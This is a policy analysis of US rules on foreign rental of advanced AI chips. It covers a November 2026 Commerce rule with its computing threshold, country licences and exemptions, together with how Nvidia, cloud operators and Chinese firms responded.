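The sponsors mainly argue that the rules should treat renting and buying alike. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga told the House. In a statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), Wyden similarly argued that foreign countries should not be able to get around an export ban by using servers over the internet.

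Renting and owning chips differ in ways that affect security, so consistency alone does not justify regulating them alike. The sponsors' argument is much stronger for training, where a renter can produce the same model as an owner.

In its letter, ARI tries to connect rented chips with the Chinese military. Brad Carson of ARI signed it with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. They cite a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership. They also cite a Financial Times report that iFlytek, which is on the Entity List, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

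The Georgetown figure makes it harder to treat a customer as harmless just because it is a private company. But it counts suppliers, many of which may have sold the military something that needed little computing power, and it does not show that any of them rented chips abroad. The iFlytek example is more relevant, because BIS had restricted that company by name but had never clearly prohibited it from renting chips.

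IAPS estimates that rental could increase China's supply of advanced AI computing by at least 60% in 2026. This assumes 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, which implies a supply of about 1.1 million without rental. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, puts rental at 24% of a larger total, an increase of about 32%. Even the lower figure would be a large increase, given that export controls are meant to limit China's computing power.

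### Could access be cut off in time?

The best objection to leaving rental open may be that a cloud company cannot take back a trained model. Neither the speakers in the House nor ARI, in its letter, raised this. How much the objection matters depends on how early in a training run the company acts.

Suppose a Beijing developer rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia for 90 days to train a model with a trillion weights. To continue an interrupted run on other machines, the developer needs the weights and some working data the training program keeps for each weight. With common methods, this comes to about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes. A 10-gigabit line can carry that in a little over three hours, so the developer can send a copy home every day. A 100-megabit line would take 13 days, so the developer might prefer to have someone carry the data home on hard drives.

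If the data centre cuts the developer off on day 60, the developer loses a day or two of work at most and keeps two-thirds of a training run. The partly trained model will be worse than the finished one would have been, since developers usually make important improvements near the end. But the remaining work amounts to 720,000 chip-hours, which 250 H100s elsewhere could finish in four months, so the cut-off would delay the model by about three months. A cut-off on day 10 would do much more damage, because the developer would need to find nearly a whole cluster's worth of computing elsewhere.

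So far, nobody has noticed such leases within ten days. ByteDance had been renting H100s from Aolani for about 13 months when the Journal reported their plans for a larger cluster. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and BIS put the company on the Entity List 17 months later, long enough for five 90-day runs in a row. These delays are an imperfect test, because the leases were generally legal and BIS was not trying to end them. But even BIS's new rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale 90 days to obtain a licence, so a 90-day run that began just before the rule took effect could finish before the deadline.

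The US government also cannot itself cut off a customer's access to a data centre in Johor. It has to persuade the operator, which may get most of its revenue from that customer. The government can threaten the operator's supply of new chips, and some operators have prepared for that. Datasection, for example, can cancel its agreements if US rules tighten. An American company such as Oracle would be easier to compel.

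Cutting off access works much better against a company using rented chips to serve a finished model. Such a company needs the chips every day and would have to replace them at once or turn users away. Cutting off access would also work against a company with a long lease. If Tencent lost Oracle's chips after two years, it would keep the models it had already trained but lose three years of further training. In a military crisis, being able to cut Tencent off would be a real advantage over having sold it the chips.

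The other half of Egan and Heim's argument, that a cloud company can watch what its customers use, depends on the company reporting what it sees. Before November 2026 the United States had no general requirement for such reports. BIS had not finalized its 2024 proposal on reporting large training runs, and its January 2026 rule required checks on remote users only for chips going to China and Macau. FDD Action lists customer checks among the measures needed to close the gap, but neither version of the bill would itself require them. BIS would have to do so by regulation.

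The United States left rental open for three years after Egan and Heim's proposal, but for data centres abroad it did not adopt the safeguards they had wanted alongside open rental.

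## The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending in the Senate. The rule took effect three days later. A Chinese developer can still log in to chips abroad without anyone needing a licence for the session, but if it rents on a large scale, someone now needs a licence for the chips.

### What needs a licence

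The rule adds an end-use control, section 744.24, to the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it knows they will be used in a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. As with purchases, a customer also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so Tencent cannot avoid the control by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

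According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers chips in classification 3A090, except the fast memory in paragraph c. It also covers computers containing those chips, related software and technology, and equivalent products that BIS classifies elsewhere because they have encryption functions.

The rule depends on where a data centre's customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is. A data centre in Japan or Germany needs licensed chips if it serves ByteDance on a large enough scale. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

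The control applies to "direct or indirect" access, which should cover arrangements like Tencent's lease in Japan, where another Tokyo company was the intermediary between Tencent and the owner of the chips. It also covers running models, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 guidance covered only training. The Bureau mentions only training in its summary of the rule, but later says it wants to limit computing power for "training or running" advanced models. If Moonshot rents a cluster in Malaysia to answer questions from users in Europe, the control applies because Moonshot is the customer.

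It is harder to say how the rule applies when a Chinese company uses somebody else's model. Suppose a bank in Shanghai sends so many questions to a model in a Malaysian data centre that answering them keeps a thousand H100s busy. The bank cannot train anything on those chips, but one could argue that it has indirect access to their computing power. Few customers use that much computing power, so the question will matter mainly to the largest Chinese technology companies.

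### Why the chip and not the session

If a server maker in California knows that a cloud company in Osaka has already signed a lease with Tencent, it needs a licence before it ships the company a thousand H100s. A seller that found the tenant for the cloud company, as Aivres did for Indosat, could hardly claim not to know about the lease.

If the Osaka company has no Chinese customers when it orders the chips, and the seller has no reason to expect any, the seller does not need a licence under section 744.24. But if the Osaka company later wants to lease the thousand chips to Tencent, it must get a licence itself. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips do not move.

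In both cases BIS controls a shipment or a change in what the chips are used for. Below the threshold, or once a licence is in place, Tencent's engineers can log in as often as they like. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the position BIS took in 2009 and 2014. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to a company in Beijing still provides a service outside the EAR.

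### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

At 15,824 TPP each, about 758 H100s reach the threshold.

Nvidia advertises 360,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for a GB200 rack of 72 chips. As with the H100, the advertised speed assumes sparsity, so BIS counts only half of it. That leaves 2,500 trillion operations per second for each chip, which gives a TPP of 40,000. The GB300 is no faster at 16 bits, but it is faster at 4 bits. Because TPP is based on the highest value at any bit length, the GB300's TPP is about 60,000.

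| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold | In servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | About 760 | 95 servers with eight chips each |
| GB200 | 40,000 | About 300 | Just over four racks of 72 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | About 200 | Just under three racks of 72 |

Four GB200 racks come to 11.5 million TPP, so a data centre could lease four but not five to a Chinese company without a licence. At 16 bits, 200 GB300s train at the same speed as 200 GB200s, but the GB300s reach the threshold while the GB200s reach only two-thirds of it.

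A cluster just under the limit can still train a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips but the same speed in 16-bit calculations. On 760 such chips, the same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. That figure leaves out experiments, which Egan and Heim estimate can double or quadruple the total. If they did, the whole project would take between 10 and 20 months.

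V3 was one of the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024. Training methods have since improved, so a developer could now get a better model from the same number of chip-hours. But Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights as V3, and a developer that spends more than a year on each model will fall behind. The threshold therefore leaves enough computing power for start-ups, university groups and specialised models, but makes it hard to compete with the leading developers using chips rented at a single site.

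All the large leases that journalists uncovered would have exceeded the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, and the cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia totals 1.4 billion, or 120 times. Even the Beijing developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia would have needed a licensed data centre if its 300 servers held H100s.

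The threshold is much lower than the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule's exception for small orders would have let a Malaysian company lease 1,700 H100s to a Chinese tenant. The rule restricted rental directly at 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster of 760 H100s running at full speed would need more than four years to reach.

However, TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long someone rents them. A company can rent 750 H100s for three years without anyone needing a licence, which gives it nearly 20 million chip-hours, enough to train seven models like V3. Renting 1,000 for a week exceeds the threshold, even though it provides only 168,000 chip-hours. Egan and Heim, and probably BIS in its 2024 proposal, would have counted the total number of operations instead. A limit on speed is easier to follow, because a data centre operator knows how many chips each customer has but may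 not know what the customer did on other machines the month before.

### Adding up sites and customers

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the facilities do not have to be near each other. If an operator runs 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta as one system for a Chinese customer, they count as 1,000.

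BIS treated distance differently in 2023, when it defined supercomputers. The new approach makes sense for running finished models, since a company can easily divide users' questions among distant sites. It matters less for training a large model, which needs very fast links between all the chips.

The definition will probably affect the largest cloud companies most. They tend to run their data centres as a single network, and 40 H100s for Chinese customers at each of 20 sites would put such a company over the threshold. Two neoclouds that share only a Chinese tenant would each have their own limit. The outcome is less clear if the tenant connects the two sites with its own software, because the operators may not know about each other.

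It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China and in another to computing power for "companies". If each customer has a separate limit, a data centre could lease 500 H100s to each of 20 Chinese start-ups without a licence. If all of them share one limit, a cloud company could exceed it by renting a single chip to each of a thousand customers, none of whom could train a large model. The shared limit seems closer to what BIS intended. Morrison Foerster, which reads the rule that way, suggests that operators consider using separate machines for customers from China and other D:5 countries. It also thinks companies should send comments on the threshold and on how customers are added up.

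Operators have another reason to separate their machines. Read literally, section 744.24 covers all AI chips going to a data centre that exceeds the threshold, regardless of who will use them. An operator in Osaka that already leases 1,000 H100s to Tencent and orders 5,000 more for Japanese banks would need a licence for the new chips. This would give BIS considerable influence over any operator that wants to expand, even if it could do little about the chips already installed.

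### Data centres inside the United States

BIS writes that the new control covers data centres "wherever located", which could include those in the United States. But BIS also calls them "overseas data centers" in its summary and says the purpose is to control the use of computing power in foreign data centres.

Under the EAR's definitions, a chip that reaches a data centre in Ohio from an American seller or a factory in Taiwan has not been exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The delivery therefore does not trigger section 744.24, and the data centre can rent the chip to a customer in Beijing without a licence. "Wherever located" most likely means that the control applies in every foreign country, including close allies.

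Chips in Ohio could still count toward the threshold if an American operator links them to chips abroad. Suppose it supplies Tencent with 400 H100s in Ohio and 400 in Johor as one system. The total exceeds the threshold, so the operator might need a licence for the chips in Johor but not for those in Ohio.

The US government can inspect a data centre in Ohio more easily than one in Johor, and can order the Ohio centre's owner to stop serving a customer. This is a reasonable argument for applying looser rules to American sites, but it is weak when the customer is training a model, because a developer can send the finished model to Beijing as easily from Ohio as from Johor.

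### New tenants for old chips

The rule also applies to chips that a data centre bought years ago. If an operator starts supplying Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer has to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that has the chips was not involved in the original export. For example, the rule covers a company that buys second-hand H100s from a bankrupt neocloud in Thailand, even if that company never promised the American exporter anything.

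An operator can reach the threshold gradually. If it leases 600 H100s to Chinese customers in January, it is at 9.5 million TPP and needs no licence. Leasing another 200 in March would take it to 12.7 million, so it would need a licence before signing that lease. It could also exceed the threshold without signing anything. If a Chinese company takes over a Singaporean customer that leases 800 H100s, those chips would count toward the threshold because the customer's ultimate parent is now in China, even if the chips, the contract and the work stay the same.

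BIS would have a reasonably strong case that an in-country transfer has occurred when an operator replaces a local university with ByteDance. Its case would be weaker after a takeover, when the same engineers go on doing the same work.

Companies also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster says the new control "sees through" a foreign-made product to the American items inside it. This changes little for an ordinary AI server, because the chips account for much of the price. It could matter more for a complete foreign-built data centre, where a seller might otherwise include the cost of buildings, generators and cooling to make the chips a small share of the total.

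### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule came out can continue for 90 days, until 17 February 2027. They must have obtained a licence by then, and applying for one is not enough. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions, for chips already on their way.

BIS's legal position is weakest for these existing services. When a data centre keeps serving the same tenant with the same chips, it is hard to identify an export, a reexport or a transfer, because the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. BIS seems to have seen the problem, since it says that an operator without a licence after the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a warning about the operator's next order of chips than a penalty for breaking the law. BIS can refuse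 that order, or put the operator on the Entity List, without proving in court that the old lease had become illegal. The threat is probably enough for most neoclouds, because they depend on buying newer chips.

One sentence in the rule may help explain why Morrison Foerster finds BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. BIS writes that a licence was already necessary to export, reexport or transfer AI chips "for" entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If "for" means only that such a company receives the chips, the sentence describes the headquarters test as most lawyers understood it. If it also covers chips that a Malaysian company bought to serve ByteDance, the sellers in many of the best-known leases should have applied for licences long before November 2026.

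Besides BIS's own opinions on cloud computing, two things count against the broader reading. BIS gave existing services 90 days to get a licence, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had considered them illegal all along. It would also hardly have needed a new section of the regulations if the old test had already covered these leases. But a company that sold chips to a data centre in 2024 knowing that Tencent would use them may still prefer to avoid a legal dispute over the question.

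### Who the customer is and what it runs

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control those customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this as a requirement for overseas data centres with such customers to identify their end users.

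This is closer than any earlier measure to the customer checks that BIS proposed for American cloud companies in 2024, and it also covers foreign companies. But BIS presents these checks as part of complying with the licence requirement, whereas the 2024 proposal would have made identifying every foreign customer a requirement in itself. A data centre with only 300 H100s cannot exceed the threshold whoever its customers are, so its operator has much less to find out about them.

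Larger data centres are supposed to check for more than the licence test covers. If Tencent owns 10% of a company run from Singapore, the data centre is supposed to find out about the stake. The stake alone does not bring the company under the control, because neither the company nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But the information might show that Tencent actually runs the company or plans to use the chips itself. Data centres now also face the Semiconductor Industry Association's question about what "headquartered" means.

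BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video in a feed or the products on a shopping page, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent depend on these systems, and without an exemption the rule would have disrupted shopping and social media services that have little to do with advanced AI models.

The exemption depends on what the customer is running, which is what a provider has the most difficulty seeing. ByteDance could use a cluster to recommend videos during busy hours and train a language model on the same machines at night, and the contract might truthfully describe the cluster as one for recommendations. A provider might notice that the chips stay busy at four in the morning or exchange data in an unusual pattern, but training a recommender system could produce the same signs. Companies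 also increasingly build recommenders from the same kind of models that write text, so even an honest customer may not know whether the exemption covers its work.

The exemption's effect would depend heavily on whether exempt work counts towards the threshold. If it does not, a data centre could, without a licence, supply ByteDance with 10,000 H100s for recommendations and another 700 for training. If it does, the exemption would be of little use to a customer that wanted both.

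### How BIS will decide

BIS will review licence applications under section 744.24 case by case. If ByteDance wants to rent Blackwell chips from a Malaysian company, BIS will consider the particular arrangement and may approve it, whereas it will normally refuse to let ByteDance buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. Renting will therefore still be easier to license than buying, although the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act wanted to treat renting like buying.

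There are reasonable grounds for the difference. BIS could approve a lease on condition that the operator keeps records, lets inspectors in and cuts the customer off when told to. Egan and Heim saw these controls as among the advantages of renting. BIS could also refuse a lease for training and allow one for serving customers in Europe.

But case-by-case review gives the administration in office wide discretion. President Trump wanted good relations with China when the rule came out, and he left for Asia that day to meet President Xi. Under the same regulations, BIS could approve most leases after an agreement between the two leaders or refuse nearly all of them after a dispute. A company that wants to build a data centre around a Chinese tenant therefore cannot plan on either outcome.

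### The licence for five countries

The other main part of the rule restricts chips by destination. Sellers now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not affect this requirement. Even a Malaysian cloud company that serves only Malaysian hospitals needs a licence for its chips.

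Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as are foreign companies whose ultimate parent is American. Whoever sends or transfers the chips has to report the transaction, and Stan writes that the reports are monthly. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, because an American operator in Johor can order new chips as soon as it needs them, while a Malaysian operator there has to wait for BIS.

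The exemption removes only the licence for the country. If the American operator's chips will serve Tencent above the threshold, section 744.24 applies as it would to anyone else. The two requirements combine as follows:

| Shipment | Licence because of the country? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian company with local customers | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian company that will lease them to Tencent | Yes | Yes |
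| 1,000 H100s to an American company in Malaysia that will lease them to Tencent | No, if the sender reports it | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s to a Japanese company that will lease them to Tencent | No | Yes |
| 500 H100s to a Japanese company that will lease them to Tencent | No | No |

The last row assumes that the Japanese company has no other Chinese customers and no linked data centres.

For Southeast Asia, the country licence may be more effective than section 744.24. Under section 744.24, a seller applies only if it knows about a Chinese customer above the threshold, and a tenant can hide behind a local company, as the Beijing developer did in Kuala Lumpur. The country licence lets BIS review every sale to a non-American buyer and ask who will use the chips, whether or not the seller knows. BIS could not do this when Indosat bought racks for INF Tech.

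The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The US government can therefore respond quickly if a crackdown in Malaysia moves Chinese tenants to the Philippines. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status under US export controls, and Entity List designations for the companies involved. The import restrictions could affect trade well beyond chips, and could cost a country that exports a lot to the United States more than its data centres bring in.

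### The end of the Diffusion Rule and a change for chip factories

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised in May 2025 not to enforce. The repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, several related licence exceptions, and the classification for model weights. It also restores the older licence requirement for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure in the 18 months between the promise and the repeal which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, because some parts had only codified earlier BIS guidance.

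The November 2026 rule applies based on who rents the chips and, unlike the Diffusion Rule, does not limit how many a country can buy. It therefore burdens far fewer countries, but it relies much more on someone identifying the tenants.

BIS has also changed the rules for companies that design chips and have a contract manufacturer make them. A factory that makes advanced chips already has to presume that they are restricted AI chips unless the designer is on an approved list or can show otherwise in certain ways. BIS has now reduced the number of ways available to designers that are based in, or have parent companies in, countries where AI chips need a licence. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia might have set up a design company there and ordered its own chips from Taiwan.

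### Who wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its 15 November press release that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies often consult each other on export controls, but BIS does not usually say that other government bodies wrote its regulations.

The announcement is puzzling because Commerce had apparently been working on such a rule itself. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was finishing one, and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Treasury and the Council may have taken over a draft from Commerce or written a stricter one to replace it, but which of these happened is not clear from the public record. The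 statement could be read as Commerce giving credit, or as Commerce making clear whom to blame if the rule went wrong.

On the day of the release, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments over Megaspeed, according to ABC News. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

BIS still has to apply the rule, although other departments wrote it. Its officials take questions, receive the public comments and decide on licences, so they will have to work out what "linked" or "commercial recommender system" means.

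### Objections and support

The government issued the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson reports that the 132-page document relies on the Export Control Reform Act to do so. BIS had also issued its October 2022 rule in interim form, and an obvious reason for not giving notice is that data centres could have bought chips for Chinese tenants in the meantime. But BIS had asked the public about rented computing in October 2023, so it had three years to propose a rule. Comments on a draft might have clarified how to count customers and linked sites before the 90 days began.

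Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for not giving evidence about each of the five countries. BIS's reasons are fairly easy to guess for four of them. Megaspeed is a Singapore company with machines in Malaysia, the White House had accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand, and Chinese trade data shows expensive servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia. Brazil is harder to explain, since none of the large leases or smuggling cases that journalists have traced involved it. India is not among the five, although C4ADS found that some diverted chips had passed through it. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but without an explanation a Brazilian company has no way to challenge the decision or to know what would reverse it.

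Bureaucracy Times also asks whether new licences will reduce smuggling more than better enforcement of the old rules would. Sending restricted chips from Malaysia to China without permission was already illegal, and someone willing to do that may also be willing to lie on an application. Still, a licence lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave. In Megaspeed's case, BIS could have asked how a company with $5.7 million in cash planned to pay for billions of dollars of hardware.

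The rule has support in Congress. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called it an important step in keeping chips out of the wrong hands. The title is somewhat overstated, because Chinese companies can still rent up to 760 H100s from one foreign data centre, and more in the United States. Some senators want to go further. The bills ABC News lists would have the Commerce Department track where AI chips are and let Congress review licences to sell them to China.

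China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote computing, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Singapore responded more cautiously and began to review the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The rule puts Singapore in an awkward position because a local cloud company now needs a licence to bring in any advanced AI chips, while an American competitor in the same city does not.

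Companies and governments can send comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licences. BIS can change the interim rule in response, but need not do so before the licence deadline. Operators with Chinese tenants therefore have to apply under the current wording, even if they expect BIS to revise it.

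## What Nvidia, cloud companies and Chinese firms did in late 2026

Companies began limiting business with Chinese tenants before BIS released the rule. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). By the end of the month, some sellers of Nvidia chips were reportedly refusing to supply any cloud company with a Chinese tenant, although the rule allows Chinese tenants below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP.

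### Nvidia's 51% limit

Five people familiar with the matter described the limit to the Financial Times. Nvidia had not imposed such a limit before. It had its sales staff and regional teams tell customers in person and put nothing in writing. The limit applies to all Nvidia customers, not only those with data centres in Asia, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026).

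Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report at first, and Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) said it was unclear whether the limit was mandatory. Later in November, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

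The reports also differ on what the 51% measures. Stan's first article refers to services and the second to chips, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, calls it a revenue threshold. Suppose a cloud company rents 1,100 H100s to Japanese customers and 1,000 GB300s to Tencent. Its non-Chinese business is 52% of the total by number of chips but only about 22% by computing power. It is probably below 51% by revenue too, because GB300s cost more to rent.

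Nvidia has no legal power over a cloud company's customers, but it decides who gets its next chips. While demand exceeds supply, it can turn one buyer away and sell to another with little loss, and the rejected buyer may have no comparable supplier.

Nvidia has also started to collect the information it would need to enforce a limit. It now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Nvidia can also reclaim the chips if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule, which gives it some control between the order and the opening of the site. After the site opens, a neocloud that replaces a Japanese tenant with a Chinese one risks only its next order, which matters a lot to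 a growing company but hardly at all to one that has finished building.

Many clouds buy complete servers from companies such as Aivres, so Nvidia also has to get server makers to apply the limit. This has been a weak point before, as when Megaspeed ordered GB300s from Aivres the month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list.

### What the limit leaves alone

Nvidia's limit applies only to new contracts, not to leases that Chinese companies had already signed. It also allows very large new leases. A cloud company with 10,000 GB300s could lease 4,900 of them to ByteDance, about 24 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. But a small neocloud that rents all of its 300 H100s to Chinese start-ups would break Nvidia's limit while staying well below the government's threshold.

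Companies that depend on one Chinese tenant have the most to lose from the 49% limit. If Aolani signed a new contract to rent 36,000 Blackwell chips to ByteDance, it would need other customers for at least 37,500 similar chips. Oracle has so much other business that even a second lease the size of Tencent's would probably not bring it close to the limit. The limit might therefore have moved Chinese tenants from small Asian clouds to large American ones.

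If Nvidia looked only at the direct customer, it would also miss some tenants altogether. For example, it would count Tencent's lease through NowNaw as Japanese business.

Nvidia may have hoped that setting its own limit would make a stricter government rule less likely. It responded to the Financial Times report by repeating its argument that American AI infrastructure has to win worldwide. A 49% allowance fits that argument better than a ban does. One person quoted in Udinmwen's article still expected the limit to "definitely hurt business".

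### The rush to reserve chips

On 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad. They feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang would lead Washington to restrict remote access.

According to the newspaper's three sources, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, some companies had asked data centre operators about reservations, and smaller AI developers were considering similar steps. None of the sources described a signed contract, so "rush" may be too strong a word.

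Reserving capacity at that point would not have helped much, because BIS gave 90 days only to data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold. A developer that signed a lease on 13 November for chips due in January did not qualify. It may have expected the government to leave existing contracts alone, as Nvidia had.

### Sellers that refuse any Chinese tenant

Two people told CNBC for a report of 26 November that sellers of Nvidia chips had warned neoclouds that they would get no chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese companies. Stan, who summarises the report, notes that this is stricter than Nvidia's own limit.

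It is also much stricter than the law. For example, a neocloud in Osaka with 5,000 H100s might rent eight of them, about 1% of the threshold, to a start-up in Shanghai. If the neocloud has no other Chinese customers and the seller has no reason to expect that to change, the seller can ship it more chips without a licence.

The seller may refuse anyway because the threshold is hard to check. The seller would have to find out how many chips each Chinese customer rents and interpret the rule's unclear wording on linked sites and multiple customers. With a ban on Chinese tenants, it only has to look for Chinese names on the customer list. A written promise to have no Chinese tenants would also help a seller show later that it made the ownership checks the Bureau of Industry and Security requires.

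When chips are scarce, a seller also risks more by supplying the Osaka neocloud than by turning it down, because it can find another buyer. If it ships the chips and the neocloud turns out to be over the threshold, the seller may face an investigation, and BIS can put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Earlier in the year, American prosecutors had charged several senior Supermicro employees with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. That case didn't involve rental, but it would make any server maker nervous about customers with Chinese connections. Morrison Foerster notes that observers also expected Congress to watch closely how the administration dealt with chip diversion.

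Two unnamed sources are not enough to show how many sellers have adopted this policy. If many have, they will shut out customers that BIS chose not to restrict, such as start-ups and university groups that need a few dozen chips. A neocloud that might have declared a small Chinese tenant also now has a reason to hide it. Sellers may relax the policy once BIS explains how to count customers.

### Halted shipments and unwanted chips

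The disruption in Southeast Asia goes beyond Chinese tenants. Nanos and colleagues, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers the customers have already ordered.

The halt is partly ordinary compliance, because most buyers in those countries now need a licence regardless of who their tenants are. Sellers may resume deliveries when BIS begins to approve applications. The halt is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the control on remote access. Refusals in Japan or Australia would be better evidence, because the remote-access control is the only new one there.

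Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects, according to the same article. The paused loans could matter more than the attempted chip sales, because a neocloud that borrows to buy servers typically repays the debt from rent, and banks can no longer be sure that Chinese tenants will be allowed to stay beyond February.

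Stan reports that thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are seeking American buyers because the rule exempts them from the new country licence. The chips for sale may also attract smugglers.

The price of renting a B300 fell by only about 7% in a month, and the rule was in force for just the last week of that month. Chinese companies were presumably still using most of the chips they had been renting, because the chips' operators had until February to get a licence.

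Black-market prices are harder to interpret. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million, but Udinmwen's headline gives that sum as the mark-up. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had ordered GB300 units, apparently racks of 72 chips, for about $3.2 million each. A black-market rack with as many chips would be expected to cost more than that, so the $2.8 million rack probably held fewer. The figure also predates the rule, so it cannot show whether losing access to rented chips has made smuggled ones more valuable.

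### $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues.

At $14,000 per chip per year, the rate in Tencent's lease from Oracle, that amount would rent about 180,000 chips for five years. If they were all Blackwell chips, they would equal about 450,000 H100s, a quarter of the 1.8 million that the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to add through rental in 2027. If they were no faster than H100s, they would equal a tenth of that total.

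The total could still be misleading, because it combines delays with cancellations. A company waiting for a licence may go ahead in March, but Moonshot has reportedly given up its $150 million deal in Indonesia. A few large contracts could also make up most of the total, since Tencent's lease from Oracle alone is worth $7 billion. Some of the affected customers may not be Chinese, because the halted shipments also delay data centres built for local companies.

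### Training at home and serving abroad

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them for users from data centres abroad. Many had been training their models abroad and running them in China.

Serving a model is easier to split among small sites than training one. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected neoclouds and use all 14,000 to answer users' questions without any site exceeding the threshold, but it could not easily train one large model on them.

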